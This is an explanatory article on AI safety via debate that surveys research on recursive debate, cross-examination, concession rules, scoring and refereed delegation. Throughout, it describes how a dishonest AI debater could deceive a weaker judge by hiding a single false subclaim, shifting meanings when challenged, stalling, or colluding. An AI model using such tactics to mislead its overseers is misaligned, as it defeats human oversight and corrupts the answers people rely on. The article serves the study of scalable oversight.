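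The 35% figure is for a careful liar, who has exactly one false subclaim in each round and a sound argument for all the others. Careless liars, such as one who spreads the excess in a false count evenly over the range, are easier to catch. Barnes and colleagues point out that each time the honest debater has to pick a half at random, it loses about half of the errors it could still have caught. If there are a thousand errors, about one is left after ten random picks. The honest debater can therefore make roughly as many random picks as the number of times the error count can be halved, which is zero when the liar has made only one error.

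Repeating the debate also helps. An honest defender with a sound tree never loses, so a single loss is enough to reject the claim. A challenger with a 35% chance of winning each debate has about an 88% chance of winning at least one of five, provided that its mistakes vary from one debate to the next. If it has a blind spot, it will make the same wrong pick every time. The judge has to be very reliable too. If the judge wrongly rejects a true leaf 2% of the time, an honest defender has about a 10% chance of losing at least one of five debates.

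### Why the 2019 team let the liar choose

In 2019, Barnes and colleagues let the malicious debater choose among the open disputes. The defender's proof shows why this was conservative. If an honest debater objects and challenges correctly, the open disputes are like the branches of a sound tree.

If the honest debater can win all of these disputes, it wins no matter how one is picked, whether by the liar, by the judge or at random. If it can win all but one, the liar will pick that one, while a random pick would usually land on another.

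So a format that works under this rule should also work under any other way of choosing among the same disputes. But a format that fails when the liar chooses might still work with a fairer rule.

The rule also penalises honest debaters for raising doubtful objections. Suppose the honest debater raises three, and each has an independent 90% chance of being right. All three are right only about 73% of the time, and otherwise a liar who knows which one is mistaken can pick it. If the honest debater raises only its surest objection, the chance that the liar has no mistaken objection to pick stays at 90% or higher. But the liar then has only one objection to pick, so the honest debater has in effect chosen the branch itself.

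Demski saw that the liar could abuse the rule by always continuing on the honest debater's objections. Those objections are about the liar's own argument, so the debate would stay inside the liar's endless tree and never reach the honest debater's short one. Shah replied that if this became a pattern, the debate could explore both debaters' arguments in parallel, which would only double the work. This holds if the debate splits once, at the start. If it split again in every round, ten rounds would produce about a thousand disputes.

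## What if a subclaim changes its meaning when challenged?

The existence argument assumes that each subclaim has one fixed meaning. But debaters write in ordinary language, so a defender can word a subclaim loosely and decide what it meant after seeing where the challenger attacks.

Barnes and colleagues reduce the trick to a claim Y with two subclaims:

1. X is true.
2. If X is true, then Y is true.

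X can reasonably be read in two ways. X₁ is true but does not imply Y, while X₂ implies Y but is false. If the challenger disputes X, the defender says that X meant X₁, and the judge finds it true. If the challenger disputes that X implies Y, the defender says that X meant X₂, and the judge agrees that it implies Y. The defender wins either way, although Y is false. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which a speaker makes a bold claim and, when challenged, retreats to a weaker one that is easier to defend.

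The existence argument still holds for each reading separately. The second subclaim is false under X₁, and the first is false under X₂. But the challenger has to pick a subclaim before the defender settles on a reading, so it needs one that is false on both readings, and no such subclaim exists.

Checking every branch wouldn't help either. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a term has different definitions in different subclaims and people judge only the leaves, an invalid argument may look valid even if the whole tree is expanded. This can happen because each leaf is true under the definition it uses.

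### The iceberg's displacement

Barnes and colleagues met this problem in their physics debates. In one, an iceberg containing an air bubble floats in a tub of water, and the air escapes. The dishonest debater argues that the iceberg then sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over.

An example shows where the trick lies. Suppose the iceberg weighs 100 kilograms, so it displaces 100 litres of fresh water. Below the waterline there are 80 litres of ice and a 20-litre bubble. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the iceberg sinks until 100 litres of ice are under water. Its weight has hardly changed, so it still displaces 100 litres and the water level stays the same.

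| Meaning of "the iceberg's displacement" | Does it increase? | Would an increase raise the water level? |
|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | Yes, from 80 to 100 litres | Not necessarily, because the ice may only be replacing air |
| The ice and the air together | No, it is 100 litres before and after | Yes |

The defender means the ice alone if the challenger disputes that the displacement increases, but the ice and the air if the challenger disputes that the water spills over.

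The honest debater can try to explain that the defender needed the total displacement to increase and is now defending only an increase in the ice's displacement. In practice this did not work reliably. Barnes and colleagues expected the problem to be worse with less familiar ideas, since volume and displacement are fairly easy for a judge to follow.

The judge can't rule against whoever is vague, because the honest debater writes under the same character limit and will be vague too. Before the air escapes, even "the displacement due to the ice" could mean either the 80 litres of ice under water or the 100 litres of water that the weight of the ice pushes aside.

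### Why asking for a definition is not enough

If a concept has only two readings, the challenger could ask one question to learn which the defender means, then pick the subclaim that this reading makes false. The method fails when the judge can't read enough text to define the concept fully, because some ambiguity always remains and the defender can use it after the challenger has picked.

Barnes and colleagues show this with a computation that runs for 2ⁿ steps and whose state (the full contents of its memory) is longer than the whole debate transcript. The halving game needs a midpoint state that means the same thing in both halves, but here the debaters can give the judge only a rough description of that state.

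In the first round the challenger can still cope. Suppose the defender claims that the computation starts in A, passes through B and ends in C, and that C is wrong. One exact state follows from A at the midpoint, and Barnes and colleagues suppose that one exact state leads to C. These two states must differ in at least one bit, and the challenger asks the defender for that bit of B. If the answer matches the state that follows from A, it can't match the one that leads to C, so the second half is false. Otherwise the first half is. (Barnes and colleagues give these two cases the other way round, which looks like a slip.)

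After another round or so, the debate covers a stretch whose start, midpoint and end are all rough descriptions. Exponentially many exact midpoints may fit some reading of the start, and exponentially many may fit some reading of the end, even if none fits both. If a state has a million bits and the challenger can ask for a thousand of them, the defender can still choose the other 999,000 after learning which half the challenger attacks.

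The debaters could instead write out their full arguments before the debate and quote from each other's text. A reader suggested this in the discussion of Barnes and Christiano's 2020 update, and the reply was that it works only for arguments short enough to write out in full. Debate was supposed to handle arguments longer than that.

### Questioning a saved copy

Cross-examination is a way to hold a debater to meanings that it never wrote down. In the 2019 rules it works like this:

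1. When a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater as it was at that moment.
2. Later, the opponent picks an earlier claim, objection or cross-examination answer, and writes a question about it of up to 200 characters.
3. The saved copy replies in up to 200 characters. It has seen nothing that happened after the statement, so it doesn't know which branch the debate followed or why the opponent is asking.
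4. The opponent can repeat the question, perhaps ten times, and show the judge one of the answers in place of an argument of its own.

The judge reads only the answers that a debater chooses to show, so the questioning takes little of the judge's time. With a language model, making the copy takes almost no work. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that it is enough to ask the same model again with the earlier messages of the debate removed.

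In the iceberg debate, the challenger asks copies whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. If they usually say only the ice, the challenger attacks the step to "the water spills over". If they usually say both, it attacks the claim that the displacement increases. Either way, the challenger can show the copies' answer if the defender later switches meanings. The defender in the prime-counting debate had to specify what "between 5 and 10" meant because the challenger had already asked a copy before objecting.

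A dishonest defender must therefore either answer consistently, which fixes the meaning and leaves the error in one particular subclaim, or answer inconsistently, in which case the challenger shows the judge the contradiction. The judge assumes that at least one debater never lies, so a debater caught in a lie should lose.

The defender could also refuse to answer, or say that the question is badly framed. Barnes and colleagues hope that the challenger can rephrase the question and then quote the evasions. They also argue that a debater who won't commit to a statement shouldn't be able to use it later. But they think some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the method. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which debaters can also inspect the internal workings of an earlier copy, which would give the challenger other evidence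 when the copy's answers don't help.

### Committing to a state that nobody can read

The same method works on the long computation. The challenger asks a copy of the defender, saved at the start of the game, for the value of bit i in the state at step k. Suppose that for every i and k the copies give one particular answer more than half the time. Those answers define an exact state for every step, so the challenger can play as if the defender had written every state down. It follows the false half each time until the dispute is about a single step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to read.

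The defender now has to state those few bits. If the bits match the copies' answers, the step is visibly wrong. If the defender changes a bit to make the step look right, the challenger asks the copies for that bit. Each copy has more than a 50% chance of contradicting the defender, so ten questions produce at least one contradiction more than 99.9% of the time.

Barnes and colleagues claim that this raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer could check in exponential time, so the proof may be exponentially long. It contains PSPACE, and theorists believe it is larger. Informally, Barnes and Christiano hope that a person need only be able to understand each step of the argument for the right answer, even if the whole argument is enormous.

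Ordinary debate stays within PSPACE because backtracking can solve the game, and backtracking lets a debater choose a different answer on every branch. A saved copy of the debater answers without knowing which branch the debate took, so it must give the same answer on all of them, and backtracking no longer solves the game.

The NEXP result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove a more modest result for debaters who do only slightly more work than the computation itself requires. Alice writes out every step, Bob names the place where he thinks she made a mistake, and the judge checks only that place. Without cross-examination, the judge's work grows with the memory the computation uses, but with cross-examination it depends on the length of a single question to a human and the logarithm of the running time. The number of human judgements is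 constant in both cases.

Cross-examination also helps with a problem that Irving and colleagues left open in 2018, where a defender simulating a random process can choose the outcomes. In the protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1. Each debater then asks an independent copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers, keep the fractional part, and set the bit to 1 if that part is no larger than Alice's probability. If either number is truly random, so is the fractional part, which prevents a dishonest debater from choosing the bit. Alice can still misstate a probability, but Bob can stop the debate and have the judge check it. The proof covers only computations in which small errors in the probabilities don't add up to a large error in the answer.

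*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a model of this protocol and calls the debater who accepts or disputes each probability the "cross-examiner". The term there does not refer to questioning a saved copy.

### What the copies must know about each other

Knowing how the defender's copies would answer a question helps the challenger decide which subclaim to attack. Barnes and colleagues assume the challenger does know this, because the two debaters are copies of one system and each knows whatever the other knows. Under that assumption, the challenger knows the defender's answer if it would be consistent, and how often each answer would come up if it wouldn't.

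People don't have this advantage, and nobody can save a copy of a person. Barnes and colleagues suggested two substitutes to use in their experiments. In the first, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can return the debate to the relevant round, have the opponent confirm the answer, and replay from there. This depends on good faith, because a losing debater could keep sending the debate back.

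The second uses teams of two. The defender's partner sees the debate only up to the disputed statement and answers the question independently. The challenger's partner then sees both answers and guesses which came from the defender's partner. A correct guess wins the debate. One commenter pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose before the judge should always take the gamble.

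The rule that lets a debater ask ten times and show one answer can also hurt the honest side. If an honest model misreads a question 5% of the time, there is a 40% chance of at least one odd answer in ten attempts, and the opponent could show the judge only that one. Another commenter raised a similar worry about questions so obscure that two honest people would answer them differently.

Barnes and colleagues were more worried about training. A dishonest debater wants its own copies to agree with each other while its opponent, who is also a copy, fails to predict them. They think this game has no equilibrium, meaning that for any pair of strategies, at least one side would want to change its own. Their example is rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. All four players are copies of each other, teammates lose if they play different moves, and they have no secret way to coordinate. A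 team that always plays rock loses to a team that always plays paper. Teammates who pick at random fail to match two times in three, which a team with a fixed move can exploit. Training might therefore cycle between strategies without settling. An honest debater has less need to coordinate, since its copies can agree just by reporting the same belief, but it is unclear whether training would settle on that behaviour.

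Later protocols don't always keep this protection. Buhl and colleagues build their safety case on prover-estimator debate, a 2025 protocol in which the opponent assigns probabilities to subclaims. They say that, unlike cross-examination, it doesn't punish a debater for using a term inconsistently across subclaims. They call this open problem "gerrymandering" and hope that a future protocol can combine the two approaches. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, also lists "path-dependent lying" among the debate problems that need more theoretical work.

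## What becomes of subclaims that are conceded or never challenged?

In each round, the challenger picks one subclaim, and the debate continues only on that one. If a defender states ten subclaims in each of ten rounds, the challenger picks ten of the 100. Nobody argues about the other ninety, and the judge rules only on the last one picked.

How much those ninety matter depends on who wins. If the challenger wins, the defender's argument contained a false subclaim, so it fails whether or not the others are true. If the defender wins, the argument holds only if all ninety are true. The judge has examined none of them, and so needs some other reason to believe them.

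### A box that produces endless electricity

In a comment on a 2024 Google DeepMind post about its safety research, bhauth gave the hypothetical example of an inventor with a large box that supposedly produces electricity forever. You have to argue against the inventor in front of your boss, who thinks the box works. You say that perpetual motion machines are impossible, but your boss has never heard of the idea. The inventor plugs something in, the box produces a little electricity, and your boss is convinced.

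Rohin Shah, one of the leaders of the team that wrote the post, replied with an argument in four parts:

1. Energy never appears or disappears. It only changes form.
2. Electricity is a form of energy.
3. The box has no infinite source of energy.
4. If claims 1 to 3 are true, the box cannot produce infinite electricity.

The inventor can dispute any of these. The debate continues on one disputed claim, which Shah would draw at random if there were several, and the other claims are dropped. If the dispute is about claim 3, the boss has to learn something about the box but doesn't need to understand the conservation of energy. If it is about claim 1, Shah would support the law with the number of experiments that have tested it, the balance of their results, the agreement among scientists and the theoretical reasons for it. One of these would become the next topic, and the others would be dropped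 too.

Suppose the inventor disputes only claim 3. The inventor might agree to claim 2 by saying "yes, electricity is a form of energy" (*concession*), or might never mention it (*silence*). Either way, once the debate moves to claim 3, the rules treat claim 2 as true until the debate ends (*stipulation*).

The judge can infer from a concession that a debater did not think the point worth disputing. Silence is weaker evidence, because the inventor may have overlooked the claim or run out of space. Stipulation alone gives the judge no evidence about whether claim 2 is true. It only makes the verdict conditional, so that the answer about claim 3 settles the argument if claims 1, 2 and 4 are true.

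A stipulated claim can also be slightly wrong. bhauth pointed out that claim 1 isn't strictly correct, because mass can turn into energy, though physicists who count mass as a form of energy would accept the claim. The mistake is harmless here because a box of finite size contains a finite amount of mass. But a boss who doesn't know physics can't tell whether a mistake like this ruins the argument.

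### Cede or challenge

Under the 2019 rules from Barnes and colleagues, debaters must concede or challenge every objection. A debater who concedes an objection must add it to their own argument. If they challenge it, the whole game may depend on that objection. At the end, the judge decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection attached or without it.

This means a liar cannot concede some objections without undermining their own claim. In the prime-counting debate, a defender who concedes that there are only 4 primes up to 10 is left with counts that add up to eight, not nine.

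A debater can safely cede a point when the objection is correct but harmless. Suppose the honest debater writes that 11, 13, 17 and 19 are prime because no number divides them. The opponent objects that each is divisible by 1 and by itself. The honest debater can cede this instead of risking the game by defending a careless sentence.

In the 2019 version of debate, once a debater challenged a subclaim, the debate never returned to the original question. By July 2020, Paul Christiano was describing a newer version in which the debate does return after settling the smaller question. Both debaters can then make new arguments, and one may realise that it should concede. Christiano thought it important that a debater who had made an untenable claim still be penalised eventually, because otherwise a liar could bluff on every point and concede only when caught.

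### What the judge should infer from a ceded objection

If the debaters cede every objection before they reach the depth limit, the debate ends early. Barnes and colleagues then tell the judge to assume two things:

- If the debaters had argued about any of the ceded objections, the judge would probably have accepted it.
- There is no obvious objection to the remaining claims that the judge would probably have accepted.

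They also say they are "pretty sure" that a judge should not update this way. In their example, a dishonest debater who currently has a 10% chance of winning should raise any objection that has more than a 10% chance of succeeding. The honest debater should challenge the objection only if the chance of winning that dispute is higher than the chance of winning the debate after conceding it.

Suppose the objection has a 15% chance of succeeding and the honest debater has a 90% chance of winning. If the honest debater challenges the objection and the debate continues there, the chance of winning drops to 85%. If conceding would leave it at 88%, the honest debater should concede. The judge would then treat the objection as probably valid, although it would have failed 85% of the time.

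The second assumption fails for a similar reason. Suppose the debater with the 90% chance notices an objection that would succeed 60% of the time. If they raised it, the opponent, who is losing badly, would challenge it, and the leading debater's chance of winning would fall from 90% to 60%. So the leading debater keeps quiet about an objection that the judge would probably have accepted.

When a losing debater leaves a subclaim unchallenged, that is therefore better evidence for the subclaim than when a winning debater does. If a debater with a 10% chance of winning raises no objection, they apparently couldn't find one with even an 11% chance of succeeding.

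A better instruction is hard to write because what the judge should infer from a concession depends on when debaters concede, which depends on what they expect the judge to infer. Barnes and colleagues left this problem open.

### What silence is worth

In competitive debating, judges often penalize a team for leaving an opponent's claim unanswered. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) carries this over to AI judges by instructing them to note any "dropped arguments", meaning claims that the other side never answered. The instructions also hold both sides to the same standard of proof.

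In recursive debate, a challenger has to leave most claims unanswered, so a judge can't simply count dropped arguments. In *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), Abram Demski considered a rule from high-school debating under which a statement is established unless someone refutes it or it is plainly false, and a refutation is decisive unless someone refutes that. He rejected the rule, though he said he hadn't analysed it much.

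Christiano answered that what the judge should infer from silence depends on how much of the debate is left. If no time remains, the judge should make a best guess. If N + 1 rounds remain and nobody challenges anything, the judge should assume that every debater could have defended each statement in a debate of N rounds. He added that this assumption is wrong early in training. Even at the end of training, the judge knows only that neither debater expected to gain much by challenging.

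Demski worried that debaters who knew when the debate would end could use the last step to say things that nobody had time to refute, and the step before that to say things that take two steps to refute. Christiano replied that the judge should be hard to convince near the end. If a debater says "X because Y and Z" with no rounds left, the judge should accept X only if Y, Z and the step to X are all self-evident. Otherwise the judge stays unsure, and the uncertainty carries up to the claims that depend on X. Demski suggested ending debates at a random moment, so that every statement would face the same risk of a challenge, but Christiano thought debate wouldn't work that way.

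At the time, the human judges at OpenAI had a looser instruction to assume that both debaters' answers were reasonable. Christiano said that this usually favoured the more helpful debater. A debater whose arguments were simple enough to settle in the time available tended to beat one who relied on claims whose opposites sounded just as reasonable.

A debater can also build its own argument without responding to the other side's. In the comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Shah and Demski disagreed about what this silence implies. Shah thought that a debater who raises no objection is admitting that the other argument would probably survive further debate, which is a bad sign even if it doesn't decide the game. Demski said that as the silent debater, he would tell the judge that he was conceding nothing, because the opponent's argument might hide its contradiction many levels down,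 or keep pushing it further away, so that nobody could say which assumption was wrong. Which reading is right depends on how hard the flaw was to find, and the judge usually can't tell that from the transcript.

### Assuming that one debater is honest

Barnes and colleagues give the judge a simpler reason to believe undisputed claims. The judge should assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. If both debaters agree on a claim, the honest one believes it, so the judge can take it to be true. The judge then only needs to look for evidence of a lie, instead of weighing the overall strength of two long arguments.

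The assumption may be false, since both debaters could be lying. Barnes and colleagues argue that this doesn't change the best strategy. If an honest debater beats every dishonest one more than half the time when the judge makes this assumption, then a debate between two liars is never stable, because either could do better by becoming honest. The judge may get such a debate badly wrong, but debaters who play well won't have it.

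Debaters don't play well at the start of training, and Barnes and colleagues hadn't worked out how the assumption would affect training. One of their worries was that the judge might reward complete honesty without reliably rewarding a debater for lying less. A commenter thought the assumption might still teach debaters to lie less, because if both lie and the judge punishes the first lie exposed, the one who lies more often will tend to be caught first. But a debater caught on a small point would start arguing that the point is irrelevant.

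Demski didn't want judges to have to pretend that statements are honest at a stage of training when many aren't. Another researcher replied in the comments on his essay that debate needs some of that trust. If judges can't rely on claims lower in the tree, presumably a fair share of those claims are false. A few false claims are enough to ruin a large tree, so most debates would give bad answers.

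Demski responded by separating two kinds of trust. A judge might trust a statement because nobody could refute it with a single reply, or because it would survive a debate of any length. Suppose a debater proposes a short route through a list of cities. If one of the distances is wrong, a single reply can point it out, so the opponent's silence is good evidence that the route is as short as claimed. If the debater instead reports the result of an enormous computation, no single reply would expose an error, so silence is evidence for the result only if the rest of the debate would have been honest too.

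He thought that training could fairly easily teach debaters to avoid lies that one reply can refute, because the opponent can punish them immediately. Developers could then freeze these debaters and train again with a judge who can consult them and so check more. Repeating this might eventually let judges trust claims about very large computations. He didn't claim to know how to make the first stage work.

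### When both debaters make the same mistake

Even an honest debater's agreement shows only that it believes the claim. An honest defender can state a falsehood by mistake, and if the challenger makes the same mistake, the falsehood is accepted without a dispute.

A false subclaim is more likely to go unchallenged when the debaters are copies of one model. Suppose a model is wrong about 1% of the subclaims it states in good faith, and ninety subclaims go undisputed. If the challenger were a separate expert with the same error rate but independent mistakes, both would be wrong about a given subclaim once in 10,000 times, so the chance of any shared error among the ninety would be less than 1%. If the challenger were a copy that made exactly the same mistakes, the chance would be about 60%. Some of these errors wouldn't change the conclusion, but the judge couldn't tell from the debate which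 ones.

Demski worried that the debaters' opening answers might agree early in training, long before they are any good, because both come from the same network. If developers then skip the questions on which the debaters agree, training never corrects those answers. Shah suggested resampling until the answers differ, or rewarding variety at first and phasing the reward out. Demski doubted that resampling would be enough, since the right answer might be very rare among the samples and the model might not yet be able to defend it. He later thought that some version of Shah's suggestions would probably work. But these suggestions apply to opening answers, where a difference is easy to spot. It is less clear how to find a mistake that both debaters make about a subclaim halfway down a tree.

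Shah considers errors of this kind to be outside debate's job. He wrote that debate won't help if the inventor sincerely believes that the box produces infinite electricity, because debate aims for the best answer given what the AI knows. Barnes and Christiano similarly describe their goal as learning anything that a model knows. On this view, the instruction that judges can take agreed claims to be true is too strong, because when two copies of a model agree, the judge learns only what the model believes.

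A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's update argued that opponents with different worldviews would never agree on whether each step is valid, because wrong beliefs come in sets that protect one another. Copies of one model should not have this problem.

### Answering as if the earlier answers were right

A debater sometimes has to accept a claim for the sake of argument without believing it. Under a 2020 rule from Barnes and Christiano, both debaters treat the defender's earlier answers as right. This keeps their probabilities consistent and also determines which claims the rest of the debate may assume.

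Suppose the defender says that a parcel left the warehouse on Monday and arrived on Monday. The challenger knows the journey takes two days but doesn't know either date. If the debate continues on the second subclaim, everyone assumes that the parcel left on Monday, so the challenger can win by explaining that it couldn't have arrived the same day, without ever finding out when it left.

The rule only helps a challenger who can see the conflict. Otherwise, the assumptions work in the defender's favour.

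Barnes and Christiano's recipe for hiding a lie splits a false claim F into A and "if A, then F". It relies on the defender being allowed to assume A if the debate moves to "if A, then F". Each A has to be substantial enough that assuming it, if it is false, would help support the answer. After many rounds, the defender is either defending something that happens to be true or has collected many false claims that it is allowed to assume, which make a false conclusion easy to defend.

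In formal logic, a conditional is true whenever any of its assumptions is false. Suppose the debate always continues on the conditional half of the argument, so that its subject is "if A, then F" after the first round and "if A and C, then F" after the second. After ten rounds, F depends on ten assumptions. If each independently has an even chance of being false, the chance that all ten are true is about one in a thousand. If even one is false, the conditional is true and a judge who rules for the defender is correct, even though the debate left a false subclaim behind in an earlier round.

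A perfect challenger would have disputed the false subclaim when it first came up. An imperfect one may have been unable to tell that it was false, and defenders rely on this to build obfuscated arguments.

### Paying to continue

Barnes and Christiano introduced a payment for continuing a debate to stop dishonest debaters from stalling. A debater who refuses to pay also indicates that it expects to gain less than the payment by continuing. Christiano had said that when a claim goes unchallenged, a judge can infer only that neither debater expected a significant gain from challenging it. The payment specifies how large a gain counts as significant.

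The number of points a debater must give up to dispute a subclaim also determines how large a lie can be before someone disputes it. Barnes and Christiano call this number small without specifying it, so suppose it is 0.05 under the logarithmic scoring rule. A claim rests on 100 subclaims. The honest debater thinks each is 99% likely to be true given the ones before it, and the dishonest debater says 99.9%. If the debate continued on one of them and the judge settled it correctly, the honest debater would gain about 0.014 points on average. That is less than the 0.05 points given up, so the honest debater lets each of these exaggerations stand.

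Small exaggerations about many subclaims can add up to a large one. If 100 independent subclaims are each 99% likely, all of them are true about 37% of the time. At 99.9% each, that rises to about 90%. If neither side makes the payment, the judge could end up believing the 90% figure even though the honest debater disagreed with every number behind it. A lower payment would let debaters challenge smaller exaggerations, but it would also make stalling easier.

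### A score that rewards honest concession

In an ordinary debate, a losing player risks nothing by continuing to argue. Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a scoring rule meant to change this. One player makes a proposal, and the players take turns replying until nobody has more to say or the debate stops at random. After each reply, the judge decides whether it defeats the previous statement, assuming the reply itself won't be refuted. A successful refutation earns 1 point, and the refuted player loses 2. Conceding or saying something unconvincing earns nothing.

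In his example, someone finds a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. The first AI suggests buying a kitten. The second says the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests taking donuts to work instead. This convinces the judge, so the first AI loses 2 points and the second gains 1. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat donuts. This also convinces the judge, so the first AI gains 1 point and the second loses 2. The second AI then concedes and loses no more points.

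The loss for being refuted has to be larger than the gain for convincing the judge, because the debate may stop before the opponent can refute a dishonest reply. Suppose a beaten player makes such a reply, it convinces the judge, and the debate has a probability p of stopping before the refutation. If the player gains 1 point for the reply and loses 1 when refuted, the expected score is 1 − (1 − p), which equals p. That is always positive, so lying is always better than conceding. If the player loses 2 points when refuted, the expected score is 1 − 2(1 − p), or 2p − 1. With a 10% chance of stopping, lying gains 0.1 points on average under the first rule and loses 0.8 under the second.

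Shah objected that the larger loss also deters honest players. Suppose the first player lies and the second can refute the lie. The refutation earns 1 point, but if the first player then finds a convincing dishonest reply, the second loses 2. So the second player should refute the lie only if the chance of such a reply is below 50%, and should otherwise concede, which lets the lie stand. Shah thought this was worse than what happens in a zero-sum game. Demski agreed that it was a serious problem, because the chance would have to be below 50% in every case.

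Vojtech Kovarik, whose analysis Demski was answering, had warned more generally against leaving zero-sum scoring. He imagined a debater who notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should mention the flaw if a confused judge means a draw, but keep quiet if it means that both sides lose. A commenter added that games that aren't zero-sum can reward debaters for colluding. Demski thought this objection treated training too much like two people striking a deal. If training rewards each system only for the immediate result of its move, a system that could gain by betraying its partner will learn to do so.

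Demski eventually agreed with Shah about misleading replies, which also undid most of his case for the rule. If such replies always exist and players can find them, no scoring rule helps, and if they are hard to find, training should already make endless arguing difficult. He concluded that the situation would have to be "pretty weird" for his scoring to help.

### Experiments that forbid conceding

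Many experiments avoid the problem by not allowing debaters to give up their answer. The AI debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) could revise their claims during the debate and could cede, challenge or ignore an objection, though the opponent could keep raising an important objection that they had ignored. But they were instructed never to concede their answer and to keep making the best possible case for it.

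Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also forbid debaters from conceding the statement they defend. They gave two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 opposite statements about a scientific or technological topic and required each to keep to one line of reasoning. They explain that developers have trained these models to be truthful, so without this requirement the two might drift towards a shared position and express it in different words.

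Forbidding concessions makes sense in an experiment, where the researchers already know the answer and want to see whether a judge can find it. But it also prevents debaters from drifting to the same answer, which the 2019 rules treat as evidence. If two debaters who were free to concede both moved to one answer, a judge following Barnes and colleagues would take that answer to be true. When debaters can't concede, they have to defend even statements they know are false, so the judge learns nothing from the fact that they never give up.

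## What must the challenger know to find the false subclaim?

Irving and colleagues based debate on the conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie. To refute a false claim in recursive debate, a challenger needs three kinds of knowledge:

1. that the claim is false
2. which of the defender's subclaims is false
3. how to show this to the judge

The challenger in the prime-counting debate had all three. It knew that there are eight primes up to 20 and that the count for the lower half was wrong, and it could lead the judge to the numbers from 6 to 10.

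Knowing that an argument is wrong, knowing which step is wrong, and being able to explain why are separate abilities, and a challenger may not have all three. Someone who reads a proof that 1 equals 2 knows immediately that it is wrong, but may need an hour to find the line that divides by zero. An experienced doctor may know exactly which step of a colleague's diagnosis is wrong and still be unable to explain why to the patient.

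The proof that an honest challenger always wins requires the challenger to find a false subclaim in every round. Knowing that the claim is false isn't enough, because that guarantees only that some subclaim is false and doesn't identify which one. The defender also chooses how to break up the claim, so the challenger can't rely on the reasoning that convinced it the claim was false. It has to be able to find the error in any argument the defender invents.

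### Debaters with unlimited computing power

The 2018 theory by Irving and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that the debaters have "arbitrary computational power" and only the judge is limited. Such a debater can check every subclaim by brute force, so when a claim is false, it can find out which subclaim is false.

They didn't expect real systems to be like this. If the conjecture held, they also hoped that the best strategy for both debaters would be to tell the truth and look for what the other had missed, that ordinary training could find this strategy, and that the resulting systems would be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures.

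They also wanted the two debaters to be roughly equal in strength, because a much stronger defender might tell lies that the challenger couldn't refute. Two copies of one model are equally strong, and the researchers suggested that each copy could also read the other's activations (the numbers a neural network computes internally on the way to its output) from earlier turns. This would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". If the defender knows which subclaim is false, its activations may reveal this to the challenger, but they can't if the defender doesn't know either.

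"AI safety via debate" also describes a game where the lie is easy to find and the only difficulty is showing it to the judge. Alice and Bob can see a photograph of a cat, but the judge can't. Each player may reveal one pixel. Alice says truthfully that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who is arguing that the picture shows a dog, says that the green is a blade of grass. Alice can see that this is false, but she has to find a consequence that the judge can check, so she points out that grass would leave some green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about a pixel that Bob can't explain away, and Alice reveals it. Informal games on the team's website suggested that lying is extremely difficult for players who know how to play.

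### Rerunning the program

Computer scientists have built systems in which the challenger can always locate the lie. Suppose a client with a weak computer pays several powerful servers to run a large program, and any of them may lie about the result. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes a protocol that gives the client the right answer as long as at least one server is honest. The method takes its name from the later journal article, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013).

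With two servers, the search for the lie works like this:

1. Both servers run the program and report the result. If they agree, the client accepts it, because at least one of them is honest.
2. If they disagree, the client asks each server for a fingerprint of the computer's complete state halfway through the program. The fingerprint is a short code produced by a hash function, which is designed so that nobody can find two different states with the same code.
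3. If the fingerprints differ, the servers already disagreed by the midpoint, so the client searches the first half. If they match, it searches the second half.
4. The client keeps halving until it finds a single step where the servers agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it. The client then carries out that step itself and sees which server lied.

Narrowing a billion-step program to one disputed step takes about 30 halvings. That step uses only a few pieces of the computer's memory, and the client can check them against the fingerprint that both servers accepted. Canetti and colleagues built a prototype for Windows programs, called Quin, and tested it on live cloud servers. They found it practical and efficient for both the servers and the client.

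In debate terms, the lying server is the defender and the honest server is the challenger. The challenger has run the program and recorded the correct state after every step, so it can tell which half contains the lie without understanding what the program is for.

This works because the program determines the steps. The midpoint of a billion steps is step 500 million, and everyone who runs the program correctly gets the same state there. A liar can misreport that state but can't choose a different way to divide the computation. In an ordinary debate, the defender can choose any subclaims that imply the claim, including ones the challenger has never considered.

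The challenger also has to do as much computing as an honest defender. Only the judge saves work.

The same method can run on a blockchain. *Refereed Delegation of Computation Using Smart Contracts* replaces the client with a smart contract, a program that the blockchain network runs. The paper builds on the framework of Canetti, Riva and Rothblum and gives protocols, with security proofs, for two servers and for any number of servers.

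A challenger might have advantages other than computing power. *Refereed Learning* (2025) extends the idea to machine learning, where a weak learner gets help from provers that may have more computing power, access to the correct answers, or knowledge of the models involved. A challenger that could look up whether each subclaim was true would not have to guess either. But debate has to work on questions where the challenger can neither rerun the defender's reasoning nor look up the answers.

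### A number that nobody has factored

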